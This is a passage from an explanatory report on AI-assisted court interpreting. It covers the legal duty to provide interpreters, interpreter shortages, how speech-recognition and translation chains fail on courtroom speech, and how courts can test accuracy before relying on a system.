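# Safeguards for AI-assisted interpreting in court: accuracy testing, limits on use, consent, human monitoring and error disclosure

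## Court interpreting and the AI systems offered to courts

A court interpreter puts what people say in court into another language so that a party or witness who does not speak the court's language can follow the case and take part in it. Software can now attempt this job. In AI interpreting, a program produces the interpretation with no human choosing the words. For example, a witness speaks Spanish into a microphone and the program produces English a moment later, as speech or captions. AI-assisted interpreting is a wider term for any arrangement in which software and a human interpreter share the work, whichever of them produces the words the court hears.

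Courts are interested in AI interpreting mainly because they cannot find or afford enough human interpreters. The Supreme Court of Ohio has barred it from legal proceedings, while Wisconsin legislators proposed allowing it in place of a certified interpreter. Positions between these two depend on a protocol, a set of safeguards that a court applies before, during and after a hearing. How extensive those safeguards must be depends on the work the human interpreter was doing.

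### The interpreter's job

In consecutive interpreting, the interpreter waits for the speaker to finish a message and then interprets it. In simultaneous interpreting, the interpreter starts after a short pause and continues while the speaker is still talking. Both definitions follow the Supreme Court of Ohio's draft *Amendments to the Rules of Superintendence for the Courts of Ohio* (2025). The draft also covers sight translation, in which the interpreter reads a document written in one language aloud in another.

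Interpreters usually work consecutively when a witness is questioned. Simultaneous interpreting suits long stretches of speech. *Guidelines for Quality Interpreting in Judicial Proceedings* (2026), from CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice, gives the example of an asylum applicant who tells the whole story without interruption while the judge listens through a headset. Simultaneous interpreting is exhausting. Escobar's *Interpreters in the Courtroom*, an outline for administrative law judges, recommends a team of interpreters for any hearing longer than 30 to 45 minutes, with a change of interpreter every 15 to 30 minutes.

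The interpreter's version of an utterance is called the rendition. It has to be complete, including any hesitations, restarts and contradictions. CEPEJ warns against any pressure on interpreters to "smooth out" what they hear, because a pause or a false start may itself be evidence. Interpreters do not give advice, explain legal consequences or mediate. If a statement is unclear, they ask for clarification instead of guessing. In one CEPEJ example, a witness points at a photograph and says that something happened "right there". The judge has the witness describe the place in words (the entrance to the parking area), and the interpreter renders that. Stopping the hearing to ask for a repetition or a slower pace is an ordinary part of the job.

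In most hearings, the court also bases its decision on the interpreter's rendition, since a judge who does not understand the witness's language has little else to go by. The transcript in an American court normally contains only the English, so an appeal court reads the interpreter's words and not the witness's. Courts expect even bilingual jurors to rely on the interpreter. In *Hernandez v. New York* (1991), the US Supreme Court upheld a conviction after the prosecutor had removed Latino jurors, saying they might not defer to the official interpretation of Spanish testimony. Unless somebody records the original speech, the court therefore in effect treats any error that nobody in the room notices as the witness's testimony.

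Courts swear interpreters in, much as they do witnesses. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 604, an interpreter must be qualified and must swear or affirm to make a true translation. Ohio has two oaths. Under the Supreme Court of Ohio's *Amendments to the Rules of Superintendence for the Courts of Ohio* (2019), interpreters swear to follow a code of professional conduct and can lose their credential for a substantial breach. State law separately has the court administer an oath before the interpreter begins official duties. Software cannot take an oath and has no credential to lose. The drafters' commentary on Ohio's AI rule raises this issue, citing the statute that has courts appoint a "qualified" interpreter and put that person under oath.

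A qualified interpreter not only speaks two languages but has also met the court system's own standard for legal proceedings, usually by examination. Ohio requires an orientation course, a written examination on English, court terms and professional conduct, a training course, and then an oral examination. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a non-profit organisation that serves the American state courts, supplies both examinations. European practice varies more. CEPEJ recommends interpreter training, preferably at university level, and public registers of people whose qualifications an authority has checked.

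When no certified interpreter is available, Ohio judges may turn to someone who scored lower on the examination, or to someone registered in a language that has no oral examination. If neither is available, they may use anyone who can show the judge proficiency and preparation. The judge has to summarise the search aloud in the hearing so that it enters the official record and an appeal court can review it. A fair comparison with software has to take these substitutes into account, because in a rare language the realistic alternative may be a person whose qualifications fall well short of certification.

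### The duty to provide one

In the United States, courts' duty to provide language access rests first on due process, the fair procedure guaranteed by the state and federal constitutions, because people who cannot follow a hearing cannot defend their interests in it. State law often goes further. Washington State Courts' *Language Access Portal*, for instance, cites a state statute that secures the rights of people who speak little or no English. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 also bars recipients of federal money from discriminating by national origin. *Machine Translation* (Spulak, 2025), a guide for the NCSC, explains that this covers discrimination against people with limited English, and that state courts must therefore give them information equivalent to what English speakers get.

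Federal policy on how to meet that duty has reversed. In August 2000 President Clinton signed Executive Order 13166, which told agencies to improve access for people with limited English and to write guidance for recipients of federal funds. On 1 March 2025 President Trump revoked it with Executive Order 14224, which made English the official language. The Department of Justice then gave notice that it had rescinded its Title VI language guidance for those recipients, a step that Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* dates to 15 April. On 14 July the department suspended its language-access website, LEP.gov, and promised new guidance within 180 days. According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Guidance Directs Federal Agencies to Minimize Multilingual Services* (2025), the department also took the view that a challenge to an English-only rule needs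 evidence of intent to discriminate.

The department nearly reversed its advice on machine translation, the automatic conversion of text between languages. In 2011 its Civil Rights Division strongly discouraged using machine translation without human review, "even if a disclaimer is added", as Spulak recounts. Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* (2025) reported that the July 2025 memo encourages agencies to use AI where they still need translations. The memo addresses federal agencies, not state courts, and neither it nor an executive order can repeal Title VI or the Constitution. A state court in Ohio or Wisconsin has the same legal duty it had in 2024, but less federal advice on how to meet it and probably less federal pressure to do so.

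In Europe, Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives everyone charged with a criminal offence the right to a free interpreter if they cannot understand or speak the language of the court. In European Union criminal proceedings, Directive 2010/64/EU also gives suspects the right to interpretation without delay, from police questioning through to the hearings, and the state pays whatever the outcome. The interpretation must be good enough to safeguard the fairness of the proceedings, and suspects must be able to complain when it is not. The Directive also calls on member states to try to set up registers of independent, qualified interpreters. It was evidently written with human interpreters in mind, but the standard it sets is based on quality and fairness.

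### The shortage

Ohio had about 250 certified interpreters in spring 2025, according to WYSU's *Ohio Supreme Court weighs proposed changes to interpreter services, could allow AI*. Four of them interpreted Haitian Creole, and all four lived outside the state, although its Haitian Creole-speaking population had recently grown. WYSO's *Amid shortages, Ohio Supreme Court amends requirements for court interpreters* reported later that year that the number of people seeking interpreting in Ohio's courts had tripled since 2014 while the roster of interpreters had shrunk. Wisconsin listed 135 certified interpreters in 2025 for more than 167,000 residents with limited English. Fewer than half of the 71 certified in Spanish lived in the state, and hearings there were running late because of a lack of interpreters, according to MultiLingual's *Proposed Wisconsin Bill Would Permit AI Translation and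 Interpreting in Courtrooms*. Austin (2026), in *Court Interpreter Shortages Leave Defendants Waiting for Justice*, reported in October that fewer than 30 full-time court interpreters cover all of Cook County, which includes Chicago.

Some of these figures count interpreters on rosters and others count staff, and a roster count overstates the supply when half the people on it live several hours away. The direction is still clear enough. Low pay is part of the cause. An interpreter in Ireland may earn as little as €11 for the day if a case is postponed at short notice, according to The Irish Times' *Translators complain of ‘ridiculous’ pay and conditions while providing services to State* (2026). Solinsky Duryea (2026) reported in *S.F. court interpreters set to walk out today over ‘unfair labor practices’* that court interpreters in Northern California planned a walkout in October 2026 over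 wages far below those of their federal counterparts. To the extent that low pay causes the shortage, better pay is a competing remedy. Ohio has tried a different one, adding new tiers of qualification and accepting more interpreters from other states.

The interest in software also comes partly from a wish to save money. Ireland's Courts Service spends about €4 million a year on translation and interpreting. In July, Murphy (2026) reported in *Courts Service considers implementing AI translators in bid to save money* that the service was looking at AI to reduce this cost.

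Ohio has little trouble finding interpreters for Spanish, Russian or Mandarin, but it is short of them for languages such as Uzbek and Bulgarian, and in rural counties. Translation software tends to do best in languages that are plentiful on the web, such as English and Spanish, and worse in the rest, as Spulak notes. Scarcity is therefore the strongest argument for AI interpreting in the languages that the software is likely to handle worst. But Wisconsin is short of Spanish interpreters too, and a rural court may be hours from the nearest interpreter in any language.

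American courts made little use of machine translation when the NCSC last surveyed state language-access managers. Of the eleven who responded, one reported using it in any form, to produce live English captions, mainly for people who are hard of hearing. Courts have used AI more to translate documents than to interpret speech. In August 2026, 35 legal and community groups called for a halt to AI-generated court translations without qualified human review. Their call followed errors in California, which Chang (2026) reported in *Automated Translation Errors in California Courts Raise Concerns Over Korean Americans’ Access*.

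### Two ways to build an AI interpreter

Many systems are chains of three programs. A speech recogniser turns the sound into text in the original language, a machine translation program converts that text into the other language, and a speech synthesiser reads the result aloud. If the court wants captions, the chain stops after translation. The system also has to identify which language is being spoken and where each utterance begins and ends, and a mistake in either spoils the steps that follow.

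Each program takes the previous one's output as given. If the recogniser gets a word wrong, the translator will usually produce a fluent translation of the wrong word. If, for illustration, the recogniser and translator each get 95 of every 100 utterances right and their errors are independent, about 90 will come through both stages intact (0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90). Turning speech into text also loses tone and hesitation, which a human interpreter tries to keep. However, the chain produces text at every step, so someone who reads both languages can use the intermediate transcript to tell whether an error occurred in recognition or translation.

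The newer design is a single speech-to-speech model, which takes in audio in one language and produces audio in the other. Developers train it on speech paired with renditions in the other language, and it doesn't need to transcribe the speech first. This can shorten the delay and lets the model carry over some of the speaker's tone and pace. It also makes the output harder to check, because there may be no transcript to help locate an error, leaving someone to compare the two pieces of audio. Some models produce text alongside the speech, but that text is a separate output and may not match the audio word for word.

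A court cannot tell by listening which design a system uses, so it has to ask the vendor. It has to ask again after updates, because a vendor can replace one component or the whole design without changing the product's name.

### The guidance, and the parts of a protocol

Four documents come up repeatedly in this field. Only Ohio's rule is binding, and it applies only to Ohio's courts. Spulak's guide, which the NCSC published in 2025 with a grant from the State Justice Institute, is advisory and does not state the Institute's official policy. It extends the term "machine translation" to speech. Ohio's rule took effect on 13 November 2025 as Rule 87 of the Rules of Superintendence (Court News Ohio, *Supreme Court Adopts Changes to Court Interpreter Rules*, 2025) and became Rule 9.09 in a general renumbering on 1 July 2026. According to the drafters' commentary, the rule may change as the technology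 advances.

The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ) adopted its guidelines on 18–19 June 2026 as practical guidance for judicial authorities. They do not bind the Council of Europe's member states, though they draw on the Convention and the Directive, which bind the states that are party to them. The SAFE-AI Task Force, which writes guidelines for the whole interpreting industry, issued voluntary guidance in June 2024. Spulak passes several of the task force's recommendations on to courts, including informed consent and a way to switch to a human interpreter at any time.

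Put together, and in the order a hearing meets them, the parts of a protocol are these:

1. Validation. The court tests the system against a stated accuracy standard before using it, and again after each change to the software.
2. A limit on use, which is a rule fixing the proceedings, stages, tasks and languages in which AI may interpret. Escalation goes with it: the switch to a human interpreter when an exchange outgrows the limit.
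3. Notice and consent. The person who needs the interpreting learns that software will do it, and accepts or refuses on the record.
4. Monitoring by a qualified interpreter, who follows both the original speech and the rendition and may stop or correct the system.
5. Correction and disclosure. Someone puts the error right at once and tells the court and the parties. This matters most for critical errors, the ones that could change a right, an obligation, a piece of evidence or a decision.
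6. A record that others can review afterwards, with the original speech as well as the rendition, for use in audits, complaints and appeals.

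## How AI interpreting goes wrong on courtroom speech

Suppose a lawyer asks a Spanish-speaking witness whether a man threatened her. She answers, "No... no me amenazó. Este... le dijo a Chuy que tenía sesenta días para pagar" (roughly, "No... he didn't threaten me. Um... he told Chuy that he had sixty days to pay"). As she says "le dijo" ("told"), she points at the defendant. This invented but ordinary answer contains a hesitation, a negative on which the whole answer depends, a nickname, a number, a gesture and several verbs with no stated subject. Each can cause an error at a different point in the system.

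### One answer through the system

The microphone may not pick up the whole answer. Witnesses speak softly, turn away from it or start talking while a lawyer is still objecting. If the objection drowns out this witness's first two words, the software receives "me amenazó", which means "he threatened me". CEPEJ warns that interruptions, overlapping speech and rapid questioning can impair accuracy however competent the interpreter is. But a human interpreter who sees the witness's lips moving knows that something is missing and can ask her to repeat it. A system that works from sound alone lacks that cue. It also can't detect the pointing finger, so it never receives the information about who spoke to Chuy.

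The system then has to separate the speakers. In *Machine interpreting competitiveness*, Ding (2026) tested five commercial systems on English speech with Chinese output in February 2026, and none marked a change of speaker. In one interview, the guest said "thank you for having me" and the host replied "Not at all". One system merged the two remarks into a Chinese sentence thanking the host for not making the guest attend in person. In cross-examination, the same fault could turn part of a lawyer's question into part of the witness's answer.

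The system also has to identify the language being spoken, which changes with almost every turn in an interpreted hearing. The World Health Organization's *Report on WORDLY AI Interpretation* (2025) describes how the organization's interpreters tested one commercial system, Wordly, on speeches in six languages. When the language changed, the software took a sentence or two to switch. It also repeated the English-speaking chair's words in English, often inaccurately. Many answers in court are only a few words long, so a system that takes a sentence to switch can miss the whole answer. Code-switching is harder still, because a witness who talks about "mi parole officer" changes language in the middle of a phrase.

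Speech recognition is the next step, and it is especially prone to errors in names and numbers. In WHO's test, Greece came out as "Chris" and Haiti as "Heidy". Many figures were also wrong, particularly those with a lot of zeros. "Chuy", a common nickname for Jesús, could easily become "Luis", and "sesenta" (sixty) differs from "setenta" (seventy) by one consonant. Spulak notes that software may have trouble with soft or accented speech and is far less accurate on some regional forms of Spanish, even though Spanish is one of its best languages. *There’s not an APP for That*, by Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, compared an AI voice app with medical interpreters in working clinics and found higher error rates for less commonly spoken languages. Ding's recordings were of native speakers with standard accents, and the sound went directly into each system, so recognition would probably be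 harder in a courtroom.

The software must also divide speech into sentences and infer the punctuation. In Spanish, "No lo vi" means "I didn't see him", while "No, lo vi" means "No, I saw him". The only audible difference is a slight pause, which a nervous witness may put in the wrong place. The software can also read punctuation aloud. *Experimenting with Machine Interpreting in the PL-EN Language Pair* (Korybski, Figiel and colleagues, 2026) reports that one system read out a full stop, beginning an English sentence with the word "Dot".

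Even with a perfect transcript, translation software has to resolve ambiguities. The Spanish verb "tenía" can mean "I had", "he had" or "she had". The program has to supply a subject in English, but the words alone don't show whether Chuy or the defendant had sixty days. Spulak describes software defaulting to "he" in such cases, or choosing a pronoun from stereotypes about doctors and nurses. Words with several senses cause similar errors. When a speaker in Ding's interview said of technical progress that "that march has just been constant", four of the five systems, but none of the 26 human interpreters, translated "march" as the month.

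In the final stage, when the listener receives the output, the problem is often timing. The delay in WHO's test sometimes exceeded 32 seconds, compared with a usual maximum of about five for a human interpreter, and the last sentences of some speeches never came out. A lawyer who sees that the witness has stopped talking may well ask the next question while the software is still interpreting the previous answer. The synthetic voice also adds errors. In Arabic, it sometimes changed a word's meaning by pronouncing the wrong vowels.

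### How errors compound

Suppose, for illustration, that the recogniser transcribes 95% of answers correctly, the translator renders 96% of correct transcripts correctly, and the synthesiser reads out 98% of correct translations correctly. If the errors are independent, the probability that an answer comes through all three steps correctly is 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98, or about 0.894. Roughly one answer in nine therefore goes wrong, although no single step fails more than once in twenty. The chance that ten answers in a row come through correctly is only about a third (0.894¹⁰ ≈ 0.33).

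Each additional step adds another chance of error. CEPEJ makes the same point about relay interpreting, in which one interpreter works from, say, Kyrgyz into Russian and another from Russian into German. Software that translates between two rare languages through English has the same weakness.

Treating the failures as independent is only an approximation, because a single cause can spoil several steps. A mumbled, half-finished sentence, for example, is hard both to transcribe and to translate. When failures fall on the same answers, fewer answers fail in total. With the figures above, the share of answers that come through intact could be as high as 0.95 if every translation and synthesis failure fell on an answer the recogniser had got wrong, and would be 0.89 if no two failures coincided. A good translator can also sometimes recover the intended word from context, which raises the share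 further.

The bigger problem for a court is that errors are concentrated in particular witnesses' testimony. If a witness's dialect lowers *a* from 0.95 to 0.75, the product drops to about 0.71. Nearly three in ten of that witness's answers are then interpreted wrongly, while accuracy for the other witnesses is unchanged. An average over all witnesses doesn't show this difference.

The weakest step also differs between systems. Ding had two expert raters check each major error against the English transcript that the system displayed, to see whether the error began in speech recognition. In a prepared speech, recognition accounted for between 62.5% and 87.9% of major errors, depending on the system. In the interview, it accounted for more than 80% in the two weakest systems but only 18.2% in the one with the best overall score. Better microphones would therefore help a weak system much more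 than a strong one, because most of the strong system's remaining errors involve context and meaning.

A single speech-to-speech model replaces *a*, *b* and *c* with one probability. Only testing can show whether that probability is higher or lower than their product. The model can still mishear, but it may be able to use tone of voice to distinguish a question from a statement.

The closest evidence comes from models that take in speech directly and produce text. *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert et al., 2025) compared six such models with 16 other systems, most of them chains. The chains were the most reliable overall, though the newest direct models matched or beat them in some settings. When speakers moved from standard Mandarin to a regional dialect, the direct models' quality scores fell by 14% to 28%, compared with 32% to 49% for the chains. Even the direct models' losses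 were large, and in court such losses would affect witnesses who speak a regional dialect.

### The errors that matter in law

The following kinds of error can change what a court believes somebody said, rather than just making the English clumsy. The real examples come from the tests above and from Braun and Singureanu (2026, in *AI, technology and the spoken word*), who ran AI interpreting on mock court hearings in English and Romanian.

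| Error | Original | Rendition | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | "Can you tell the court whether you have children?" | "Children" (Braun and Singureanu) | The witness answers a question nobody asked |
| Addition | "He had a knife." | "He had a knife in his hand." (constructed) | Possession becomes a threat |
| Reversed negation | "I can't say it wasn't him." | "I can say it wasn't him." (constructed) | Uncertainty clears a suspect |
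| Wrong person | A woman "commits suicide" | "he commits suicide" (Korybski and colleagues) | The court attributes an act to someone else |
| Wrong number | A fall "by about 70%" | A fall "to about 70%" (WHO) | A small remainder becomes a large one |
| Wrong legal term | "until the evidence satisfies you" | "until the evidence pleases you" (Braun and Singureanu) | A standard of proof becomes a matter of taste |
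| Invented content | "some engineering leads" within a company | An engineering information leak, and a question about who did it (Ding) | The record contains an event that nobody mentioned |

One utterance can contain several of these errors. The phrase about evidence comes from a direction on the presumption of innocence. The Romanian output also garbled "unless and until" and addressed the court in the informal singular. Braun and Singureanu judged that a lay listener could not reliably work out the legal meaning, and might take the direction to mean that the defendant was in fact innocent.

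AI tools can mistranslate even simple-looking legal terms. Spulak reports that staff of the National Center for State Courts watched a pilot in which a court's translation tool routinely rendered "court" as various kinds of sports court. Omitting a single word can also change the meaning. *Let's Test Your Ethics*, an exercise from NAJIT, the American association of judiciary interpreters and translators, describes a hypothetical courtroom display that sometimes drops "allegedly", "approximately" or "attempted", and a sentence that loses "attempted" describes a different crime.

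Human interpreters also make errors, but in a different mix. In about seven minutes of Ding's interview, the five systems averaged 12.8 major errors of meaning or logic, and the 26 interpreters averaged about 4. The interpreters made more major omissions, averaging about 3 each against 0.8 for the systems. They were following conference practice, in which dropping a minor detail to protect the main message is a recognised technique. A court wants a complete rendition, so it would count many of those omissions as faults. An error of meaning, however, gives the listener false information rather than just less information. Ding used only one recording of each type of speech, so the exact figures may not carry over to other speakers.

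Other studies found a similar contrast. Ioannidis's *Simultaneous Interpreting and AI Text-Mediated Output* compared the official Greek interpretation of three European Parliament speeches with machine translation. According to Ding, the interpreter made 49 errors, mostly omissions, and the software made 28, with similar rates of major errors. But the software worked from written text, so it did not face the problems of live speech. Korybski and colleagues compared human and AI interpreting of a live lecture in Warsaw in June 2025. In three samples totalling about 2,000 words of original speech, accredited interpreters made 11 errors, students made 27, and two commercial systems made 53 and 51. A higher proportion of the systems' errors distorted the meaning.

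Software that omits little from a long speech can still lose parts of a witness's examination. Braun and Singureanu gave serious errors one point and lesser errors a half or a quarter. When the software interpreted simultaneously from English into Romanian, it scored 6.37 error points per 100 words, of which omissions made up 0.18. In consecutive interpreting from Romanian into English, it scored 12.38, of which omissions made up 7.55. An English court would normally hear a Romanian witness's answers in this mode and direction. In the other direction, the software produced nothing for the question "Where had you been earlier that day?" Short turns may cause these omissions, since they give the software little context and little warning that someone has begun to speak.

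### Hesitation, ambiguity and register

An interpreted answer can misrepresent a witness even if it gets all the facts right. Judges and jurors assess credibility partly from how people speak, and a witness who says "I... I think it was him" sounds less sure than one who says "It was him". *Specialised Experts in Court* (2025), an experiment with 50 Mandarin–English interpreters in simulated Australian hearings, treats hedges, fillers and discourse markers such as "well" as central to procedural fairness because they affect the weight of evidence and what a speaker seems to intend.

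CEPEJ wants interpreters to keep such features even though listeners tend to expect fluent, coherent speech. According to its guidelines, a vulnerable speaker's pauses, silence or apparent inconsistency may come from stress rather than evasiveness, and the judge decides what they mean.

Software can lose these features at several steps. A recogniser may delete repeated words and self-corrections before translation begins. Korybski and colleagues encountered this problem while preparing their data, and checked the transcripts from OpenAI's recogniser by hand to make sure they included such words. The transcript also doesn't show how long a pause lasted. In WHO's test, the synthetic voice was extremely monotonous, so a listener would have learned little from it about the speaker's state of mind.

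Most of the systems in Ding's test, however, translated repetitions and fillers literally, and only one seemed to suppress them. Ding counted the literal versions as a weakness because conference audiences prefer clean speech, but a court might prefer them. A literal translation can still lose the hesitation. The Spanish filler "este" also means "this", so the constructed witness's "Este..." could come out as a puzzling "This". A processing delay can also look like hesitation, so a judge who waits ten seconds for an answer in English may not know whether the witness or the software was slow.

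Ambiguity is easier to lose, because the output doesn't show that the original was ambiguous. According to CEPEJ, ambiguity often comes from vague references, unclear pronouns, unfinished statements or culturally dependent expressions. With "tenía sesenta días", a human interpreter could tell the court that the subject is unclear, and the judge could ask the witness who had sixty days. An AI interpreter would normally produce "he had sixty days" or "Chuy had sixty days". If it picks Chuy, the English record will contain a definite statement that the witness never made, and the lawyers will have no reason to ask about it.

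Register, the level of formality and style, can shift in the same way. Suppose a witness says the equivalent of "I never done nothing to him" and the software produces "I did not harm him". The facts are much the same, but the witness sounds like a different person. In a scenario invented by NAJIT, the software makes a defendant's answer sound more confrontational than it was.

### Why a fluent error goes unseen

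Translation software learns from large amounts of well-formed text and produces probable output, so it can turn even a wrong input into a natural sentence. A struggling human interpreter usually shows it by pausing, correcting a phrase or asking for a repetition. According to *Bridging the Usability Gap* (2026), a paper on the design of interpreting software, current systems default to the most probable output even when their confidence is low, without alerting the listener. The paper names legal proceedings as a setting where this becomes a safety issue.

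A judge who knows only English can check whether the interpreted answer responds to the question and fits the other evidence, but a fluent error may pass both tests. For example, "He had seventy days to pay" is as plausible an answer as "He had sixty days to pay". The witness knows what she said but does not know enough English to notice the error. In the pilot where the tool translated "courts" as sports courts, the wording confused the public, and the staff could not see why because they did not speak the language.

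*The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories*, from the blog rpstranslations (2026), describes two American cases in which an older version of Google Translate made errors, one obvious and one plausible. In Pennsylvania in 2018, the software turned part of a driver's answer into a string of words about a bear, a girl and a suitcase. This was obviously wrong, but the state trooper carried on. In Kansas in 2017, a trooper typed "Can I search the car?" and the software produced "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which is closer to "Can I look for the car?" The driver said yes. Because the question was good Spanish and the reply made sense, nothing in the exchange revealed the mistake. In both cases the courts suppressed the evidence from the search, but only after the wording was closely examined.

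Current software produces much less gibberish than those tools did, which makes the remaining errors harder to spot. Biel (2026), in *AI Literacy for Legal Translation*, writes of an "illusion of quality" in AI-generated legal translations. Fluent text can encourage automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's output even when it may be wrong. Biel is discussing written translation, where a professional can compare the two texts and reread them, whereas people in a hearing must respond to a rendition within seconds. Braun and Singureanu also warn that users may judge interpreting by its fluency and miss inaccuracies, but note that research on how listeners receive AI interpreting is lacking.

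Human interpreters' errors can also go unnoticed for a long time. Open Forum's *Lost in translation* (2026) describes a trial in the Supreme Court of Victoria, Australia, in which more than 200 errors emerged in a human interpreter's rendering of an Arabic-speaking witness's evidence. The trial continued only after a second interpreter had reviewed the evidence and the transcripts had been reworked.

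## Testing accuracy before a court relies on a system

A judge who can't detect a fluent but wrong interpretation during a hearing depends on someone having checked the system for such errors beforehand. A court can do this validation itself or leave it to a body it trusts. A vendor's claim that its product is "95% accurate" is no substitute, because the figure doesn't show whether words, sentences or meanings were counted, whose speech the vendor used, or who decided that a rendition was right.

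A court has to settle most of the details of a test itself because there is little ready-made guidance. The SAFE-AI Task Force published part of an evaluation toolkit in August 2025. According to Slator's *AI Interpreting Solutions Evaluation Toolkit*, the toolkit advises organisations to run pilots in real-world conditions but does not define low or high risk, and the part on technical specifications had not yet appeared when Slator wrote.

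### What a test has to fix

An accuracy result applies only to the language and direction tested. In the World Health Organization's test, a speech by the Australian delegate scored 83% in French but 53% in Chinese. In Braun and Singureanu's mock hearings, the software did better at consecutive interpreting from English into Romanian than from Romanian into English.

Accuracy can also vary between speakers of the same language. In WHO's test, the Russian and Uzbek delegates both spoke Russian, but the English rendition scored 71% for the Russian delegate and 16% for the Uzbek delegate. The Uzbek delegate had a heavier accent and the chair interrupted the speech, so accent may be only part of the reason. Still, a test using only the Russian delegate would have greatly overestimated accuracy for the Uzbek delegate. Test recordings need to cover the dialects and accents of the people who come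 to the court.

Whether a system outperforms human interpreters can depend on the type of speech. On a prepared speech, the best of the five systems in Ding's study had a lower error score than 22 of the 26 interpreters in the first half and 21 in the second. On an unscripted interview, the same system outperformed only 3 interpreters in the first half and 6 in the second. A court that tested this system on a judge reading a standard explanation of rights would learn little about its performance in cross-examination.

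Mock hearings are better test material than isolated sentences because, as *Bridging the Usability Gap* points out, live interpreting also requires sustaining turn-taking and keeping track of the participants. Braun and Singureanu's mock hearings included opening speeches, examination and cross-examination, and closing speeches, with law students and native speakers playing the roles.

The test audio should come through the courtroom's own microphones, with the room's usual noise and echo. If the court plans to load a glossary of legal terms and names, the test should use the same glossary. Raters should judge what the listener receives. WHO's graders found significant differences between a system's written output and the words its synthetic voice spoke, so they graded the audio.

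Raters also need something to compare the output with, such as a reference rendition (a human version of the same utterance). But no utterance has only one correct rendition. Raters for the federal interpreter examination accept every viable version, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Examinee Handbook* (2024). For a machine test, qualified interpreters can agree in advance on what any acceptable version must keep, including ambiguities that the judge ought to hear.

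The raters must know both languages and have no stake in the result. *SimulS2ST-Omni* (2026), which presents a speech-to-speech system, used five evaluators drawn from its authors and their laboratory. They rated 15 samples in each direction and ranked the laboratory's system first for adequacy. The paper acknowledges that these scores may carry some bias because the evaluators were not professional interpreters. For some language pairs, WHO had no grader who knew both languages, so graders worked from an English translation of the speech. For one Chinese speech, they judged only whether the output was comprehensible, so a fluent error could pass.

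Ding used a stronger arrangement, in which two experienced interpreters scored machine and human transcripts together, with the names removed. In an earlier trial on five human performances, their separate scores for meaning agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.97 (1 would be perfect agreement). But with so few performances, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.74 to almost 1, so a court would want to check agreement on many more.

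The court also needs to set the pass mark before it sees the results. Otherwise it may be tempted to choose one the product has already met.

### What each measure misses

Word error rate (WER) measures speech recognition. Someone compares the system's transcript with a correct one and counts the words the system substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I). Dividing by the number of words in the correct transcript (N) gives the rate:

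WER = (S + D + I) / N

Word error rate counts all words equally, so a harmless error and a serious one can produce the same score. The invented witness who said "No... no me amenazó" ("No... he didn't threaten me") and went on to mention Chuy and the sixty days used 15 Spanish words in her whole answer. If the recogniser deletes the filler "Este" and one "no", the rate is 2/15, or about 13%, and the facts are still correct. If it deletes both "no"s instead, the rate is the same, but her denial becomes an accusation. Word error rate also excludes every error that happens after recognition, and it may not apply at all to a speech-to-speech model, which doesn't need to produce a transcript.

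Automatic translation scores assess the output in the other language. The older ones, such as BLEU, count how many short runs of words the output shares with a human reference translation. Downie and Moorkens (2026) explain in *What do the metrics mean?* that such scores began as a quick way for developers to tell whether a change had improved their system. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches the reference, not how well it serves its purpose. In one of Braun and Singureanu's examples, a translation gives the time a suspect left the scene as 20:45 instead of 22:45. Its BLEU score stays fairly high because nearly all the words match, while a correct paraphrase scores lower.

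COMET, a newer score, comes from a program trained on people's ratings of translations. It copes better with paraphrase and often picks up a changed number. But it can be badly wrong about a single courtroom utterance, as these examples from Braun and Singureanu show:

| Original | Romanian output, translated back | COMET score |
|---|---|---|
| "Thank you. You may read it." | "Thank you. Maybe you read it." | 92 |
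| "What did the officer say or do when you woke up?" | "When did you wake up?" | 76 |
| "How did you come to be in possession of the bag?" | Mostly nonsense | 43 |
| "Where had you been earlier that day?" | Nothing | 36 |

The second rendition, the most fluent error, got the highest score. It changes the question and leaves out the police officer, yet it scored above the average of 69 for consecutive interpreting from English. COMET did much better on averages, ranking the three combinations of mode and direction in the same order as the human raters did. Automatic scores are therefore useful for comparing systems or spotting a sudden drop in quality, but they can't show that a particular rendition is safe.

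Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *EviSI* that scores designed for text may not consistently separate a faithful adaptation from an error of meaning. Their alternative, a large language model using criteria developed with professional interpreters, reproduced the human ranking of English-to-Chinese systems overall. Even the top-ranked system may still be unfit for court, however. Spoken output must also be transcribed before a text measure can score it, and *SimulS2ST-Omni* notes that the speech recogniser can bias the score.

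In weighted human scoring, bilingual raters mark each error and rate its severity. The best-known scheme is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which a major error commonly counts as much as five minor ones. Ding used the same ratio after asking ten practising interpreters how many minor errors equal a major one. In the first half of the interview, the best system made 11 major errors and 17 minor ones, which gave it a score of 11 + 17/5 = 14.4. One of the human interpreters scored 13.6, with 11 major errors and 13 minor ones. Although the totals are close, a court also needs to see the counts for each type of error, because ten of the system's major errors distorted the meaning and one was an omission, while the interpreter made four distortions and seven omissions.

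A weighted average can also hide a serious error. The Romanian output garbled a direction on the presumption of innocence that was 33 words long in English, and Braun and Singureanu deducted 4.5 points for it. If this had been the only faulty sentence in a session of 3,300 words, the accuracy score would have been about 99.9%, even though the defendant had heard a distorted account of a fundamental rule of the trial.

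In court interpreter exams, raters mark selected words and phrases in a script, called scoring units, as right or wrong. The National Center for State Courts' *Common Oral Interpreting Exam Performance Deficiencies* (2021) lists ten categories of unit, including numbers and names, legal terms, register, slang, words that add emphasis or precision, and phrases that are easy to drop because of their position in a long sentence. According to the center's *Oral Exam Development Information* (2020), its exams spread the units evenly, and at least two approved raters mark each exam. Oregon's version has 90 units in the consecutive part and 75 in the simultaneous part, according to the Oregon Judicial Department.

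This method suits courts because it checks the details they care about, and a court could play the same kind of script to a machine. But every scoring unit counts the same, so losing a "not" may lower the score no more than mishandling a slang word. Marking only the units can also miss errors elsewhere in the sentence, which matters more for software because it sometimes invents content. In a machine test, raters would also need to read or listen to the whole rendition and record any critical error, whether or not it falls within a scoring unit.

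### What the tests have found

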